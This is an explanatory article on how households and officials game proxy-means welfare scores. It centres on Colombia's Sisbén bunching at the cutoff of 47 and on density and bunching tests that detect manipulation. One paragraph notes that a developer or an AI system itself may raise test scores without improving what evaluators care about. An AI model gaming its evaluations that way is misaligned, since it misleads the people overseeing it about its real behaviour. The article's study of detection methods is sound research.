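# How people game known eligibility scores, and what this shows about testing AI systems

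## What is a proxy-means test, and why can its score be gamed?

A proxy-means test is a formula that estimates how poor a household is from traits an interviewer can see or ask about, such as the roof, the water supply and the schooling of the head of the household. Governments use these tests to allocate cash, health insurance and other benefits where they cannot check incomes. A household qualifies if its score falls on the eligible side of a cutoff, so anyone who can change its answers can change the decision. In several countries, officials or households did this once they understood the scoring.

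Checking income directly works where most people draw a wage that an employer reports to the tax office, but it works badly where many people farm, trade or take jobs off the books. A test of declared income loses precision once more than 20 percent of employment is informal, according to *Methods That Rank People According to Welfare*, part of a 2022 World Bank handbook. Chile introduced the first rudimentary proxy-means test in 1979 for this reason, and the method spread through Latin America and then well beyond.

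Governments measure living standards closely, but only for a few people. National surveys typically reach between 0.001 and 0.01 percent of a country's population, according to *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2025), and surveying everyone regularly would cost far too much. Bangladesh's 2010 survey ran to 40 pages and more than 400 items of spending, and interviewers visited each household every other day for two weeks. *A Simple Poverty Scorecard for Bangladesh* (2017) instead uses ten questions, on matters like the material of the walls and the number of fans. If reported consumption decided who got paid, Sahoo and colleagues add, people would also have a reason to misreport it, and nobody can easily verify what a family ate last week.

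### How a survey becomes a formula

In the small survey, statisticians know both what each household consumes and what its home is like. They use it to fit an equation:

log(consumption) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + error

Each x is a trait (for example, 1 if the dwelling has piped water and 0 if it does not), and each b is the weight that makes the equation fit the survey best. Interviewers then collect only the traits from everyone else. A computer multiplies each trait by its weight and adds the results to get the household's predicted consumption, which is its score. *A Poor Means Test?* (Brown, Ravallion and van de Walle, 2016) evaluates this common version. A Kenyan cash programme for orphans began with a cruder one, which asked 17 yes-or-no questions and counted a household as poor if it answered yes to eight.

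The Kenyan example comes from *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance* (Leite, Tesliuc and colleagues, 2022), which also describes how statisticians choose the traits. They look for traits that predict consumption and that an interviewer can easily observe, partly to prevent fraud. They test the formula on households they left out when fitting it, and simulate what would happen at different cutoffs. Weights often vary by region, because owning livestock may indicate that a farmer is prosperous, but a city family without livestock isn't necessarily poor. Indonesia used 500 separate formulas, one for each district.

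The cutoff determines whether a family with a given estimate qualifies. Several programmes may use the same scores, each with its own cutoff. Brown and colleagues observe that almost everywhere, everyone the test identifies as poor gets the same payment, however poor their score suggests they are. Two families whose scores are half a point apart, on opposite sides of the cutoff, may live in much the same way, yet one gets the full benefit and the other gets nothing.

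Even when people answer honestly, the test misclassifies many of them. An inclusion error means accepting someone outside the programme's target group, and an exclusion error means rejecting someone inside it. Brown and colleagues measured both in nine African countries. When they counted the poorest 40 percent of people as poor, the formula missed 36 percent of the poor, and 31 percent of those it selected were not poor. In a population of 1,000, roughly 144 poor people would be rejected and 115 others accepted.

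The results were much worse for the very poor. When the cutoff was set at the poorest 20 percent, the formula missed 81 percent of them. The regression pulls its predictions towards the average, so it greatly overestimates what the poorest families consume. A programme can avoid some of these omissions by accepting the 20 percent of people with the lowest scores, whatever their predicted consumption. The two error rates were then equal, at 51 percent, because each poor person left out frees a place for someone who is not poor.

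These figures make gaming harder to judge. A family that lies to get under the cutoff may be one that the formula had wrongly excluded, in which case the lie corrects an exclusion error. A manipulated score shows only that somebody changed an answer, so an investigator needs separate evidence about how those families live to know whether the money went to the wrong people.

### A worked example

The scorecard below uses four of the illustrative weights from Leite and colleagues, multiplied by 100 and rounded to give points.

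| Trait | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Head has secondary schooling or more | 0.0881 | 9 |
| Piped water inside the dwelling | 0.4471 | 45 |
| Electric or solar lighting | 0.1178 | 12 |
| Gas for cooking | 0.5607 | 56 |

Suppose a programme pays households with 60 points or fewer. The head of one family finished secondary school, and the family has an indoor tap and electric light and cooks on firewood. It scores 9 + 45 + 12 = 66 and gets nothing. If the head tells the interviewer that he left after primary school, the score drops to 57 and the family qualifies, though it is no poorer than before. The interviewer can see the tap and the light but has no quick way to check the schooling.

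A family with all four traits scores 122. No single lie is enough for it to qualify, since even denying the gas cooker leaves it with 66 points. Gaming is easiest for families already close to qualifying, so it can produce bunching, an excess of cases just on the favourable side of the cutoff.

### What people need to know to game a score

Three pieces of information would help the family with 66 points: which questions count, how many points each one carries, and where the cutoff lies. A government can publish or withhold each of these separately. The questions are the hardest to hide because families hear them in every interview, although a long questionnaire may include many that carry no points. A family that knows the points can choose the least risky lie that lowers its score enough, and if it also knows the cutoff, it can avoid lying more than it needs to. With all three pieces of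 information, the family changes one answer and lowers its score to 57. If it knew only the questions, it might deny the schooling, the tap and the light together and score 0, but an interviewer who could see the tap would probably notice the lie.

Governments differ in how much they disclose. Anyone can read the Bangladesh scorecard. Brown and colleagues report that programmes elsewhere sometimes keep the variables and weights secret "for incentive reasons", and that in other cases the formula is too complicated or too badly explained for the public to follow. They quote fieldwork from Nicaragua by Adato and Roopnaraine, whose informants gave explanations for the choice of beneficiaries that ranged from a random lottery to divine intervention. People who understood so little about the selection could hardly have aimed for a particular score.

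They could still have guessed which answers would help them. Even without knowing the weights, people can suspect that owning a flat-screen television counts against them. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites an experiment by Banerjee and colleagues in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report ownership by 16 percent in a follow-up survey. But the helpful answer is less obvious for livestock than for televisions, and people who guess which answers help still don't know how many to change.

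### Who changes the score, and how

People outside the household can also change its score. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010), a study of Colombia's first national poverty score, the Sisbén, describes three ways this can happen. The interviewer can write down something different from what the family said, a data-entry clerk can alter the record afterwards, and an official can tell someone to change the score.

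Officials can game a formula more easily than families can. A family gives one interview and has to commit to its answers before it sees a score, but a clerk with the scoring program can try different answers until the total drops below the cutoff. Releasing a formula to officials may well therefore do more damage than releasing it to the public.

False answers are misreporting, whoever supplies them. Camacho and Conover also mention anecdotes of Colombians who moved or hid their possessions, or borrowed and lent children, before an interview. This is misreporting too, because the family has staged what the interviewer sees, even though the interviewer may record it accurately. A family that sells its gas cooker or puts off connecting to the water main is not misreporting, because it has really changed its behaviour so that a truthful answer earns fewer points. If its income is the same as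 before, this is still gaming. It is arguably worse than lying, since the family ends up living with less to look poor.

Some changes in a family's score are real and have nothing to do with gaming. Leite and colleagues note that a family may spend its benefit on repairing its house and then score as better off at the next assessment, even though its own earnings haven't risen. One remedy is to set a higher cutoff for leaving a programme than for entering it, as Mexico's Oportunidades did.

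Officials can also suspect gaming without having measured it. When Georgia revised its formula in 2013–15, it set out to remove durable goods that households could easily hide, because many people believed households were hiding them. That belief may have been right, but people in Georgia also believed that the benefit was making recipients work less, and evaluators tested that belief and found it was wrong. Suspected gaming is only a reason to check the data.

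### Goodhart's law

The general problem is called Goodhart's law. Once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The economist Charles Goodhart was writing about British monetary policy in "Problems of Monetary Management", his paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia, that paper contains the first reference to the law.

In a proxy-means test, the law operates through the weights. The 0.56 for cooking gas reflects a pattern among surveyed households. If the weight comes from a regression on the logarithm of consumption, as it usually does, households with gas consumed about 75 percent more than otherwise similar households without it. A family that denies owning a cooker lowers its score but does not become poorer. Leite and colleagues stress that such a model only predicts and makes no claim about causes.

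Björkegren and colleagues describe this formally. The designer fits the rule to x(0), the traits people show when nothing depends on them, then applies it to x(ŷ), the traits they show once the rule ŷ is in force. A rule that fits x(0) well may fit x(ŷ) poorly. How much the two differ depends on how hard it is for people to change each trait, and the original survey contains no information about that.

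People who test AI systems face a similar problem. They use scores on visible tasks to judge something they cannot observe directly, such as whether a system will behave safely in use, and a developer or the system itself may find ways to raise the score without improving what the testers care about. Welfare records are useful to them because they show, on a large scale and with dates, how people responded to a known formula. The Colombian data that Camacho and Conover analysed cover about 18 million people in urban areas, with interviews from both before and after local officials learned the formula, some time after July 1997. The manipulation also left traces that researchers can count years later, such as batches of families in the same town and month with almost identical answers.

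## What happened in Colombia when officials learned the formula?

Colombia's 1991 constitution led to a large rise in social spending, and a 1993 law required the state to direct that money to the poorest. The government created the Sisbén to identify them. Municipalities began interviewing in 1994, and the first version ran until 2003. Camacho and Conover give their fullest account of it in a March 2010 working paper. The abstract of their 2011 published article gives the same sequence of events, though the article's web appendix revises some of the smaller estimates.

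### A national score in local hands

The score ran from 0 for the poorest families to 100 for the least poor. It was the sum of points for fourteen traits, covering schooling, housing, utilities, and the family's make-up and income. Camacho and Conover's appendix lists them all. Income per person could add up to 13.7 points, more than any other trait, and the main earner's schooling could add up to 12.5. A dirt floor added no points, a cement floor 3.7 and a tile floor 5.9.

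An urban family with 47 points or fewer could get subsidised health insurance, which was the score's main use until 2002. Programmes for housing, schooling and food for the elderly later used it too. One changed answer was often enough to make a family eligible. If a clerk recorded that the main earner had left secondary school early instead of finishing it, the score fell by at least 2.3 points, enough for a family with 49 points to qualify.

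The central government wrote the questionnaire and supplied the computer program that calculated the scores. Municipalities decided when to interview, ran the fieldwork and processed the answers. They had instructions to go door to door in poorer neighbourhoods, while people in richer ones could ask for an interview. The resulting database holds 25.8 million people. Camacho and Conover left out rural areas, where the cutoffs were different, and wealthier neighbourhoods. They analysed the remaining 18 million or so people, about 40 percent of Colombia's population. Most households had only one interview, so the evidence has to come from patterns across many families rather than from comparing the same family's answers before and after officials learned the formula.

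### Interviews before elections

At first, few people understood how the system worked. McGee (1999), in *'Technical, Objective, Equitable and Uniform'?*, reports on ten months of fieldwork in a village of some 150 households. Hardly anyone there knew in late 1996 what the Sisbén was. Most families didn't have the card that proved their score. When one couple's baby had suspected meningitis, the father asked the mayor for a card as a favour. The mayor was also illegally charging 1,000 pesos per card, almost half a day's wage.

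Many Colombians believed that having the interview was enough to qualify, so a mayor could please voters just by sending interviewers. The number of interviews rose sharply around the mayoral elections between 1994 and 1997, most noticeably before the 1997 election. Camacho and Conover call this strategic but not necessarily corrupt, since an interview could be honest whenever it took place. But in November 1997 a headline in *El País* quoted an official denying that he had traded Sisbén places for votes.

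Some of the early records were false for other reasons. McGee heard about an interviewer whose assigned community consisted largely of evangelical Christians. They refused to answer questions about health care because they believed God decided whether they lived or died, so he filled in the forms himself at home. He presumably didn't know how many points his answers would earn. Answers made up this way make scores less accurate, but there is no reason for the scores to cluster on one side of a cutoff.

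### The jump at 47

Some time after July 1997, the National Planning Department explained the formula to municipal administrators in a presentation, which it also distributed as a pamphlet. Camacho and Conover used a form of density test to estimate, for each year, how abruptly the number of interviews dropped as the score passed 47.

| Year | Estimated drop at 47 | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 0.03 | Mayoral election |
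| 1995 | 0.08 | |
| 1996 | 0.08 | |
| 1997 | 0.02 | Formula reaches officials after July; mayoral election |
| 1998 | 0.87 | |
| 1999 | 1.21 | Recession |
| 2000 | 1.42 | Mayoral election |
| 2001 | 1.68 | |
| 2002 | 1.57 | |
| 2003 | 1.55 | Mayoral election |

The estimates appear to be in percentage points of the year's interviews. If interviews were spread evenly over the scale, each score would have about 1 percent of them, so a drop of 1.7 between neighbouring scores is very large. The first four estimates are not distinguishable from zero, but all six from 1998 onwards are significant at the 1 percent level. The drop grew until 2001 and then levelled off. Meanwhile, the pre-election surges in interviewing disappeared.

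### How officials changed the scores

Camacho and Conover checked whether people had cheated by typing lower totals over the real ones. They put each family's recorded answers through the official formula and compared the result with the recorded score. The points for housing and utilities matched in over 99 percent of households, those for education in 97.5 percent, and those for demographics, which include income, in 88.6 percent. The distribution of recalculated scores also jumped at 47, which would not have happened if people had altered only the totals. So in most municipalities the false information was already in the answers. The test can't show who put it there, because a household that lied and a clerk who changed the form afterwards would leave the same record.

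Most of the mismatches in the demographic points came from the minimum wage figure that data-entry clerks typed into the program. The program measured income in multiples of that year's minimum wage, so if a clerk entered too high a figure, everyone in the batch looked poorer. A family with 0.55 minimum wages per person should have received 5.4 points for income, but it received 2.2 if the clerk typed in double the true wage. The discrepancy turns up in 720 of the 785 municipalities that have records. Notas de Política, a policy bulletin from the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá (April 2010), lists it among the signs of manipulation, whereas Camacho and Conover allow that it could have been an accident. An accident seems at least as likely, because it is easier to believe that nearly every town hall sometimes typed in the wrong year's wage than that nearly every one thought of the same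 trick.

A few municipalities clearly overwrote totals. Nearly all the point values have four decimal places, and only two combinations of answers produce a whole number (these must be the lowest answer to everything, which gives 0, and the highest, which gives 100). Yet four municipalities in a single department recorded other whole-number scores, which averaged 20 and were all below the cutoff. Scores of exactly zero were also suspiciously common after 1998, mostly in eight municipalities, where 14,354 families had them. To score zero honestly, a family would need a dirt floor, a straw roof, no toilet, no schooling and the worst answer to everything else.

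The largest group of suspicious records came from a search for repeated answers. Camacho and Conover looked for families whose points in all four groups were identical to those of another family interviewed in the same municipality and month. Some honest answers will also match, since neighbours often live in similar houses, so the researchers flagged only the places and months with the highest shares of matching families. This left about 415,000 people, or 2.3 percent of the urban records. Their scores were concentrated between 35 and 47, and 97 percent of them scored below 47, compared with about half the people in a 1993 national household survey. About 91 percent of the interviews took place after 1997, but this is hard to interpret without knowing the share of all interviews that took place after 1997.

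One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people in a single day, and all of them scored 31. At the average household size in the data, that is roughly 13,000 homes. The people lived in different neighbourhoods but had the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and the records listed the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk. (Notas de Política dates the episode to 2002 but spreads it over several municipalities.) Somebody had evidently found a set of answers that passed and reused it. Households could not have produced this by copying their neighbours, because they would have needed families of the same size and ages to get the same score, and they had to show identity papers and birth certificates.

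These 45,000 people don't contribute to the jump at 47, because their score of 31 is well below the cutoff. Whoever invented their answers wanted them to qualify safely and didn't try to place their scores just under the cutoff.

### Why a mayor would do it

Camacho and Conover explain the change of method with a model of a mayor seeking votes. The mayor chooses two quantities. One is n, the share of interviews to hold before the election, and the other is p, the share of people above the cutoff whose scores he will lower. An interview helps only voters who are truly below the cutoff, and a lowered score helps only those above it. Each activity costs the mayor something, including the risk of exposure, and the cost rises with the square of the amount: ηn²/2 for interviews and cp²/2 for cheating. He weighs these costs against the value of winning. The best choices are:

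p = ψφRb(1 − F)/c

n = ψφRbF/η

Here R is what holding office is worth to the mayor, b is what the benefit is worth to a voter, and F is the share of people already below the cutoff. φ and ψ measure how easily a small favour can sway voters and tip the result, and the authors treat ψ as the closeness of the race. A mayor therefore cheats more when the race is close or the office is valuable, and less when cheating is costly. He also cheats less in a very poor town, where most people already qualify.

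The pamphlet made cheating easier, which in the model means a lower c. If c falls to a quarter of its old value, the mayor lowers four times as many scores. But c does not appear in the equation for n, so he should keep holding as many interviews before elections. The release of the formula can therefore explain the jump at 47 but not the end of the interview surges. For the latter, Camacho and Conover point to voters learning that an interview was worth little without a score of 47 or less, a factor the model leaves out.

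Mayors had reason to seek votes even though they could not serve consecutive terms, because they could help their party's next candidate and run for other posts later. The secret ballot let voters take the benefit and vote for someone else, but vote-buyers had a way round it, known as the carousel. The first voter smuggled out a blank ballot that an election official had signed. An organiser marked it and gave it to the next voter, who put it in the box and brought out another signed blank. A mayor could also delay a family's card or its enrolment in the insurance scheme.

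### Close elections and larger jumps

If mayors were cheating for votes, the jump should be larger where the vote was close. Camacho and Conover measured closeness as 1 minus the winner's share of all votes less the runner-up's share. The average was about 0.82, a lead of 18 percentage points. They used the previous election's result because cheating could affect the current one. They compared the number of scores just below 47 with the number just above it during the six months of campaigning, allowing for fixed differences between municipalities and between years.

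When the previous winner's lead was 18 points narrower, the jump was larger by 0.18 of a standard deviation, or about a sixth of the jump's average size. The jump was also clear in many places without a tight race, so electoral pressure explains only a modest part of the variation between municipalities. The estimate is based on only 132 observations.

The researchers repeated the analysis for two periods with no campaign under way. The estimated effect of electoral closeness was −0.03 in the six months before the campaign and 0.07 in the same months a year earlier, and neither was distinguishable from zero. The first result supports the electoral explanation fairly well. The second supports it less, because the margins of error are wide enough that 0.07 and the campaign estimate of 0.18 could be the same effect.

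The evidence on monitoring is weaker still. Municipalities with more community organisations or more newspaper readers had smaller jumps, as the model predicts if scrutiny makes cheating riskier. But a difference of one standard deviation in either measure went with a jump only 0.04 of a standard deviation smaller, and only about 0.03 in the appendix to the published article. The towns compared may also differ in many other ways. As predicted, poorer municipalities had clearly smaller jumps in the working paper, but in the appendix that relationship is weaker and often not statistically significant.

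### Could something else have caused the jump?

The formula itself does not seem to explain why more scores fell just under 47 than just over it. Camacho and Conover counted how many of the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers lead to each score. The number peaks at around 600 million for a score of 50, with nothing unusual at 47. This count treats every combination as equally likely, which is unrealistic because families with no schooling seldom have marble floors. But they also found no jump at 47 when they applied the formula to real families in national household surveys.

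Those surveys also help check whether the recession of 1999 explains the change in Sisbén scores. The economy shrank by 4.2 percent that year, and many families must have become poorer. People answering the surveys had little reason to lie, because their answers did not decide their benefits. Camacho and Conover calculated scores from the surveys of 1993, 1997 and 2003. In 1994 the Sisbén scores looked much like those from the 1993 survey. By 2003 the Sisbén scores had moved towards the poor end of the scale, and the number of scores dropped abruptly after 47, while the distribution of survey scores remained smooth. There was no survey in 1999, but the recession is unlikely to explain the drop at 47, which was already large in 1998. A general fall in living standards would also shift the whole distribution without causing an abrupt drop at one score.

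The most serious alternative is that municipalities got better at finding poor people. They chose whom to interview and when, so later interviews might simply have reached poorer places. Camacho and Conover tested this in three ways:

- They tracked the poverty rate of the municipalities doing the interviewing each month and found no significant trend.
- Within municipalities, they counted interviews by type of neighbourhood. Apart from the election surges, the numbers stayed fairly steady, with a slight rise after 2000 in the very poorest category.
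- In four large municipalities, they used the 1993 census to compare the blocks that interviewers visited before and after 1998. They give results for one of the four, which had a sharp jump after 1998, and its later blocks were no poorer.

The last test covers only a few large municipalities, with results shown for only one. But even a large shift towards poorer neighbourhoods would be unlikely to produce a sharp drop at 47, because families' scores vary within each neighbourhood.

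The remaining explanations are that households lied or that interviewers helped them out of kindness. Camacho and Conover accept that both may have happened and might have lowered scores in general, but they argue that neither explains why the jump appeared when it did or why it was exactly at the cutoff. This is less convincing than their other answers, because households and interviewers could also have learned about the cutoff around that time. Notas de Política says the formula became public in 1997, not that only officials learned it. The 45,000 identical records show that central manipulation took place, but not what share of the jump it accounts for.

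### What the timing proves

The estimated drop at 47 grew from almost nothing in 1997 to 0.87 in 1998, just after the pamphlet came out. The timing strongly suggests that the two are related. Public understanding of the rules was probably growing more gradually, and on its own would be expected to make the drop grow gradually too.

However, this only compares earlier years with later ones. A stronger test would need some municipalities to have received the formula later than others. Their scores before they received it could then be used to estimate what would have happened without it. The release date is also vague, and the further growth in manipulation between 1998 and 2001 could have several causes. Officials may have been telling one another how to manipulate scores, or voters may have been asking them to do it more often.

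Municipalities already had the program that calculated the scores, so a clerk in 1995 could have changed answers until a family passed, without seeing the list of points. But the scores around 47 show little sign that this was common. Trial and error may have been too much work, in which case the pamphlet was decisive. Or clerks may not have bothered because voters were still content with an interview, in which case the jump would have come sooner or later without the pamphlet. The Colombian data can't separate these explanations, because officials learned the formula at about the same time as voters learned to care about the score. The government evidently took disclosure seriously as a cause, since it withheld the formula of the second Sisbén, introduced in 2003.

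### How many people, and did it do harm?

Camacho and Conover estimate that about three million people had their scores changed between 1994 and 2003. That is about a third of the number who should have qualified according to the household surveys. They put the cost at about 7 percent of the health and social security budget.

Camacho and Conover call this a "back of the envelope" calculation, and it is no more reliable than that. The repeated answers account for only 415,000 people, a seventh of the total. The rest cannot be identified individually, and their number depends on how many low scores would be expected from the surveys. Some municipal officials told Camacho and Conover that they had sent interviewers to the poorest neighbourhoods first. If many did, some of the extra low scores were genuine and three million is too high. The cost is even less certain, because a family with a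 qualifying score still had to collect its card and enrol before it could receive benefits.

Camacho and Conover ask whether this did harm. The manipulation only lowered scores, so it let people in without directly pushing anyone out. If the formula correctly identified the neediest, the money spent on the extra people could have done more for families truly below the cutoff. If mayors were rewarding supporters, the spending was probably wasteful too. But if the people let in were poor, the cheating made up for a flaw in the formula and made Colombia's welfare system fairer.

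Some evidence supports this last possibility. In the 1993 survey, people with a score of 47 each lived on about 15 percent of the minimum wage, and the adults had fewer than five years of schooling on average. Families a point or two above the line can't have been much better off. The system was also leaving out many poor people before the jump appeared. *Focusing on the subsidized health regime in Colombia* found that in 1997 only 8.9 million of the country's 19 million poor were in the two levels that qualified, an exclusion error of 53 percent.

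McGee saw errors of this kind in a village where the rural cutoff was 30. An elderly couple in poor health, who lived off a small plot and a failing shop, scored 32 and got nothing. A family with land, livestock, good horses and an informal dentistry business scored 21 and qualified. The health worker and the police inspector had the highest scores because they were the only residents with regular salaries that anyone could check. The richest man in the village, who owned two trucks, a bus and dozens of cattle, scored 11 points below them, partly because the questionnaire did not cover land, vehicles or animals. An official could have corrected the elderly couple's exclusion by breaking the rules and taking three points off their score.

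But a mayor buying votes had no particular reason to choose such couples, and we can't tell from the records how often he did. For the 45,000 who supposedly scored 31, even the answers about how they lived are fake.

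## How does bunching reveal manipulation, and what does it miss?

Identical answers revealed that 45,000 Colombians had been given false scores of 31, but the broader sign of manipulation was the sudden drop in the number of scores above 47. Economists look for the same pattern in tax returns and exam results, mainly using two tools. A density test checks whether the number of cases jumps at the cutoff, while a bunching estimator estimates how many cases have moved across it.

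### The density test

*Manipulation of the Running Variable in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (McCrary, 2007) explains the idea with a drug trial. A doctor sends heart patients at random to two waiting rooms, planning to give the drug to everyone in room A and a placebo to everyone in room B. If the patients hear about the plan, some will walk from B to A. The doctor may not see them move, but room A will be fuller than expected.

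To run the test, a researcher first draws a histogram of the scores with very narrow bars, none of which straddles the cutoff. The researcher then fits a smooth line to the heights of the bars on each side separately, giving most weight to the bars nearest the cutoff. Where the lines reach the cutoff, they give two estimates of the density there, f₋ from the left and f₊ from the right. McCrary measures the jump as the difference between their logarithms:

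θ = ln f₊ − ln f₋

Without a jump, θ is zero. Its standard error is approximately

√[(1/nh) × (24/5) × (1/f₊ + 1/f₋)]

where n is the number of cases and h is the bandwidth, the distance from the cutoff within which cases count. If θ is more than about twice its standard error, chance is an unlikely explanation. The width of the bars makes little difference, but the bandwidth matters a good deal, and McCrary recommends choosing it by eye with an automatic rule as a guide.

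Cattaneo, Jansson and Ma (2018), in *Simple Local Polynomial Density Estimators*, do without the histogram. They smooth the running total instead, meaning the share of cases at or below each score, and take its slope at the cutoff as the density. This leaves the researcher with only the bandwidth to choose. Their test statistic is the plain difference between the two densities divided by its standard error:

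T = (f₊ − f₋) / standard error

Both tests assume that the density of scores would be smooth at the cutoff if nothing depended on it. They also treat the score as continuous, which is reasonable for the Sisbén, with its four decimal places, but less so for a scorecard that gives whole points. Conventional tests can perform poorly on such scores, according to *Testing for Manipulation in the Regression Discontinuity Design* (2016), which proposes a version designed for them.

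McCrary tried the test on two kinds of vote in the United States. In contested elections to the House of Representatives between 1900 and 1990, narrow Democratic wins were about as common as narrow losses, as expected when thousands of voters can't coordinate. In House members' votes on bills, McCrary found strong evidence of a jump at the winning line. Members can see how their colleagues vote and can trade support on one bill for support on another, so the bills that reach the floor tend to be those that will just pass. This can happen without cheating, so the jump shows only that somebody could control which side of the line the result fell on.

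### Counting the cases that moved

Emmanuel Saez, Raj Chetty and others developed the bunching estimator in research on income tax. Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, adapted it to notches, which are points where a person's total tax bill jumps. A welfare cutoff is much the same, because a household one point over it loses the entire benefit.

The researcher sets aside the scores close to the cutoff and fits a curve to the number of cases at all the others:

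expected(s) = a₀ + a₁s + a₂s² + …

Extending this curve through the gap gives the number of cases expected at each score without a cutoff. The excess is the sum of observed minus expected cases on the favourable side of the cutoff, and the shortage is the sum of expected minus observed cases on the other side. Suppose a programme pays households with 47 points or fewer, and the curve predicts 1,000 households at every score.

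| Score | Expected | Observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 1,000 | 1,300 | +300 |
| 46 | 1,000 | 1,400 | +400 |
| 47 | 1,000 | 1,700 | +700 |
| 48 | 1,000 | 600 | −400 |
| 49 | 1,000 | 500 | −500 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 500 | −500 |

There are 1,400 more households than expected at scores of 45 to 47 and 1,400 fewer at 48 to 50. This suggests that 1,400 households that should have scored 48 to 50 ended up with 45 to 47. If so, 47 percent of the 3,000 households that should have narrowly failed now pass, and they make up 32 percent of the 4,400 that narrowly pass. The matching totals support this explanation, since households dropping out of the data would leave a shortage without an excess. But these figures aren't enough to tell which of the 4,400 households should have failed, whether the households or the clerks changed the answers, or whether those households were poor.

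If every household within reach of the cutoff had moved, nobody would be left at 48, yet 1,600 households remain at 48 to 50. Kleven and Waseem used this idea to study Pakistani income tax records from 2006 to 2008. Just above each notch was a range of incomes where people could have kept more money by earning less, so in theory nobody should have been there. But about 90 percent of the wage earners in those ranges stayed there, as did 50 to 80 percent of the self-employed. Some probably didn't know the rule, and others couldn't easily adjust their incomes. The number of people who bunch is therefore a poor guide to how many would gain from doing so.

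The estimator assumes that the true distribution is smooth and that people respond to the cutoff only within the range the researcher excluded when fitting the curve. Lu, Wang and Xie (2024), in *Identifying Causal Effects under Kink Setting*, show how the second assumption fails when a tax rate rises on all income above a threshold. People far above the threshold then also cut their earnings, which distorts the data used to fit the curve. A single welfare cutoff is less likely to cause this, but a benefit that shrinks gradually as the score rises could.

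The density test instead compares the heights on either side of the cutoff. With heights of 1,700 and 600, θ is ln(600/1,700), or −1.04. Its standard error is about 0.06 with a bandwidth of three points, so the drop is very unlikely to be chance. In a small town with the same pattern but a hundredth of the households, θ would still be −1.04, but the standard error would be ten times larger, at 0.60. The result would no longer be significant at the usual 5 percent level, even though 14 of the 30 households that should have narrowly failed had moved across.

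In *Manipulation Tests in Regression Discontinuity Design*, Fitzgerald (2024) argues that researchers often wrongly conclude from that result that nobody manipulated the scores. He proposes deciding in advance how large a jump would be negligible, then testing whether the data rule out anything larger. When he did this for 45 cutoffs from 36 publications, the data could not rule out a jump of 50 percent, or the equivalent fall of a third, in over 44 percent of cases. People may not have manipulated those scores, but the evidence was too weak to show that they hadn't.

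### False alarms

Scores can pile up at a cutoff for reasons other than manipulation. People tend to state their incomes in round numbers, so a programme with a limit of 1,000 pesos a month would probably find a spike at exactly 1,000 even if nobody knew the limit. Similar spikes at 900 and 1,100, where there is no cutoff, would be evidence of rounding.

The way a score is calculated can also produce spikes. In June 2004, 1,820 students in New York City scored 77 on a biology exam, about twice as many as scored 76 (915) or 78 (917). Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) explain in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* that the exam's conversion chart turned two raw totals into a 77 but only one into each of the neighbouring scores. If 77 had been the pass mark, this would have looked like cheating. The researchers corrected for it by dividing the number of students at each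 score by the number of raw totals that led to that score. Camacho and Conover counted the answer combinations behind each Sisbén score for the same reason.

Second attempts can also cause bunching without any dishonesty. Students who narrowly fail an exam often retake it, while those who narrowly pass don't, so scores build up above the pass mark. Dee and colleagues avoided this by using only each student's first attempt. The same problem arises when a welfare office lets rejected households ask for another interview, because answers vary a little between interviews and some households will qualify the second time by luck.

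People may also change what they really do. Kleven and Waseem compared the bunching in wage earners' taxable incomes with the bunching in the wages that others had reported for them, which are hard to falsify. They concluded that about two-thirds of the response was real. A worker who cuts his hours to qualify for a benefit really does have a lower income, so he hasn't gamed a programme meant for people on low incomes.

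### Gaming that leaves no jump

Suppose every household in the example hides enough possessions to lower its score by three points. Those at 48 to 50 move to 45 to 47, and those at 51 to 53 take their places. Every score still has 1,000 households, so neither tool detects anything. Yet 3,000 extra households now qualify, more than twice as many as when the bunching was obvious. Dee and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has this limit, since it can't distinguish teachers marking everybody a little generously from students knowing a little more.

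Households that lower their scores further than they need to can also be hard to detect, depending on where they start. If 1,400 households with scores of 48 to 50 spread out over all the lower scores, they would leave a gap just above the cutoff. The increase just below the cutoff would be too small to account for that gap, which would be another clue. But if the 1,400 households came evenly from every score between 48 and 100, each score would lose only about 26 households, too few to notice.

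The density test misses manipulation when equal numbers of people are moved across the cutoff in each direction. McCrary imagines teachers marking an exam that decides which students go to summer school. They fail some students who had just passed, because summer school would help them, and pass an equal number who had just failed, because it would harm them. The number of students on each side of the pass mark stays the same, even if the teachers change many results.

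A family can also change who counts as a household. If two elderly parents with no earnings register separately from the working son they live with, they may get a very low score even if all their answers about themselves are true. Their score depends on their own traits, so it need not fall near the cutoff. An investigator would be more likely to notice a sudden increase in small, elderly households than bunching at the cutoff.

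All these cases matter when a government keeps its formula secret. People who know which answers help, but not how many points each is worth, can lower their scores but can't aim for 47. If bunching disappears after the government hides the formula, people may be gaming it just as often, but less precisely.

Checks that don't depend on the cutoff can find some of the manipulation that bunching misses. A search for repeated answers can catch copied households at any score, since inventing thousands of different ones is a lot of work, but it will miss a clerk who varies the answers. Recalculating scores exposes overwritten totals but not false answers. For widespread understatement, the best check is a survey in which people have nothing to gain by lying, like the ones Camacho and Conover used. The survey has to cover similar people at about the same time, or a real difference in living standards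 will look like lying.

Earlier scores for the same households are an even better comparison. *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation* (McConnell and Millán-Quijano, 2022) compares households' first and final scores in Georgia and finds that only the final scores bunched at a cutoff.

### How teachers marked New York's exams

New York's high school exit exams, the Regents, are an unusually good test of the bunching estimator. To graduate, students had to pass exams in five core subjects, and the main cutoffs were 55 and 65 out of 100. Teachers marked papers from their own school and had to mark maths and science papers with scores of 60 to 64 a second time, so they knew which students were about to miss the higher cutoff.

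Dee and colleagues analysed about 1.6 million core exams that students in New York City took between 2004 and 2010. They knew in advance from the marking rules which scores a teacher could easily have pushed over a cutoff. They set those scores aside, fitted a curve to the rest, and averaged the excess above the cutoffs and the shortage below them, relative to that curve. They estimate that teachers inflated 43.9 percent of the scores that would have fallen just below a cutoff, or nearly 6 percent of all exams. Students could not have done this, because only the markers had the charts that converted raw marks into final scores.

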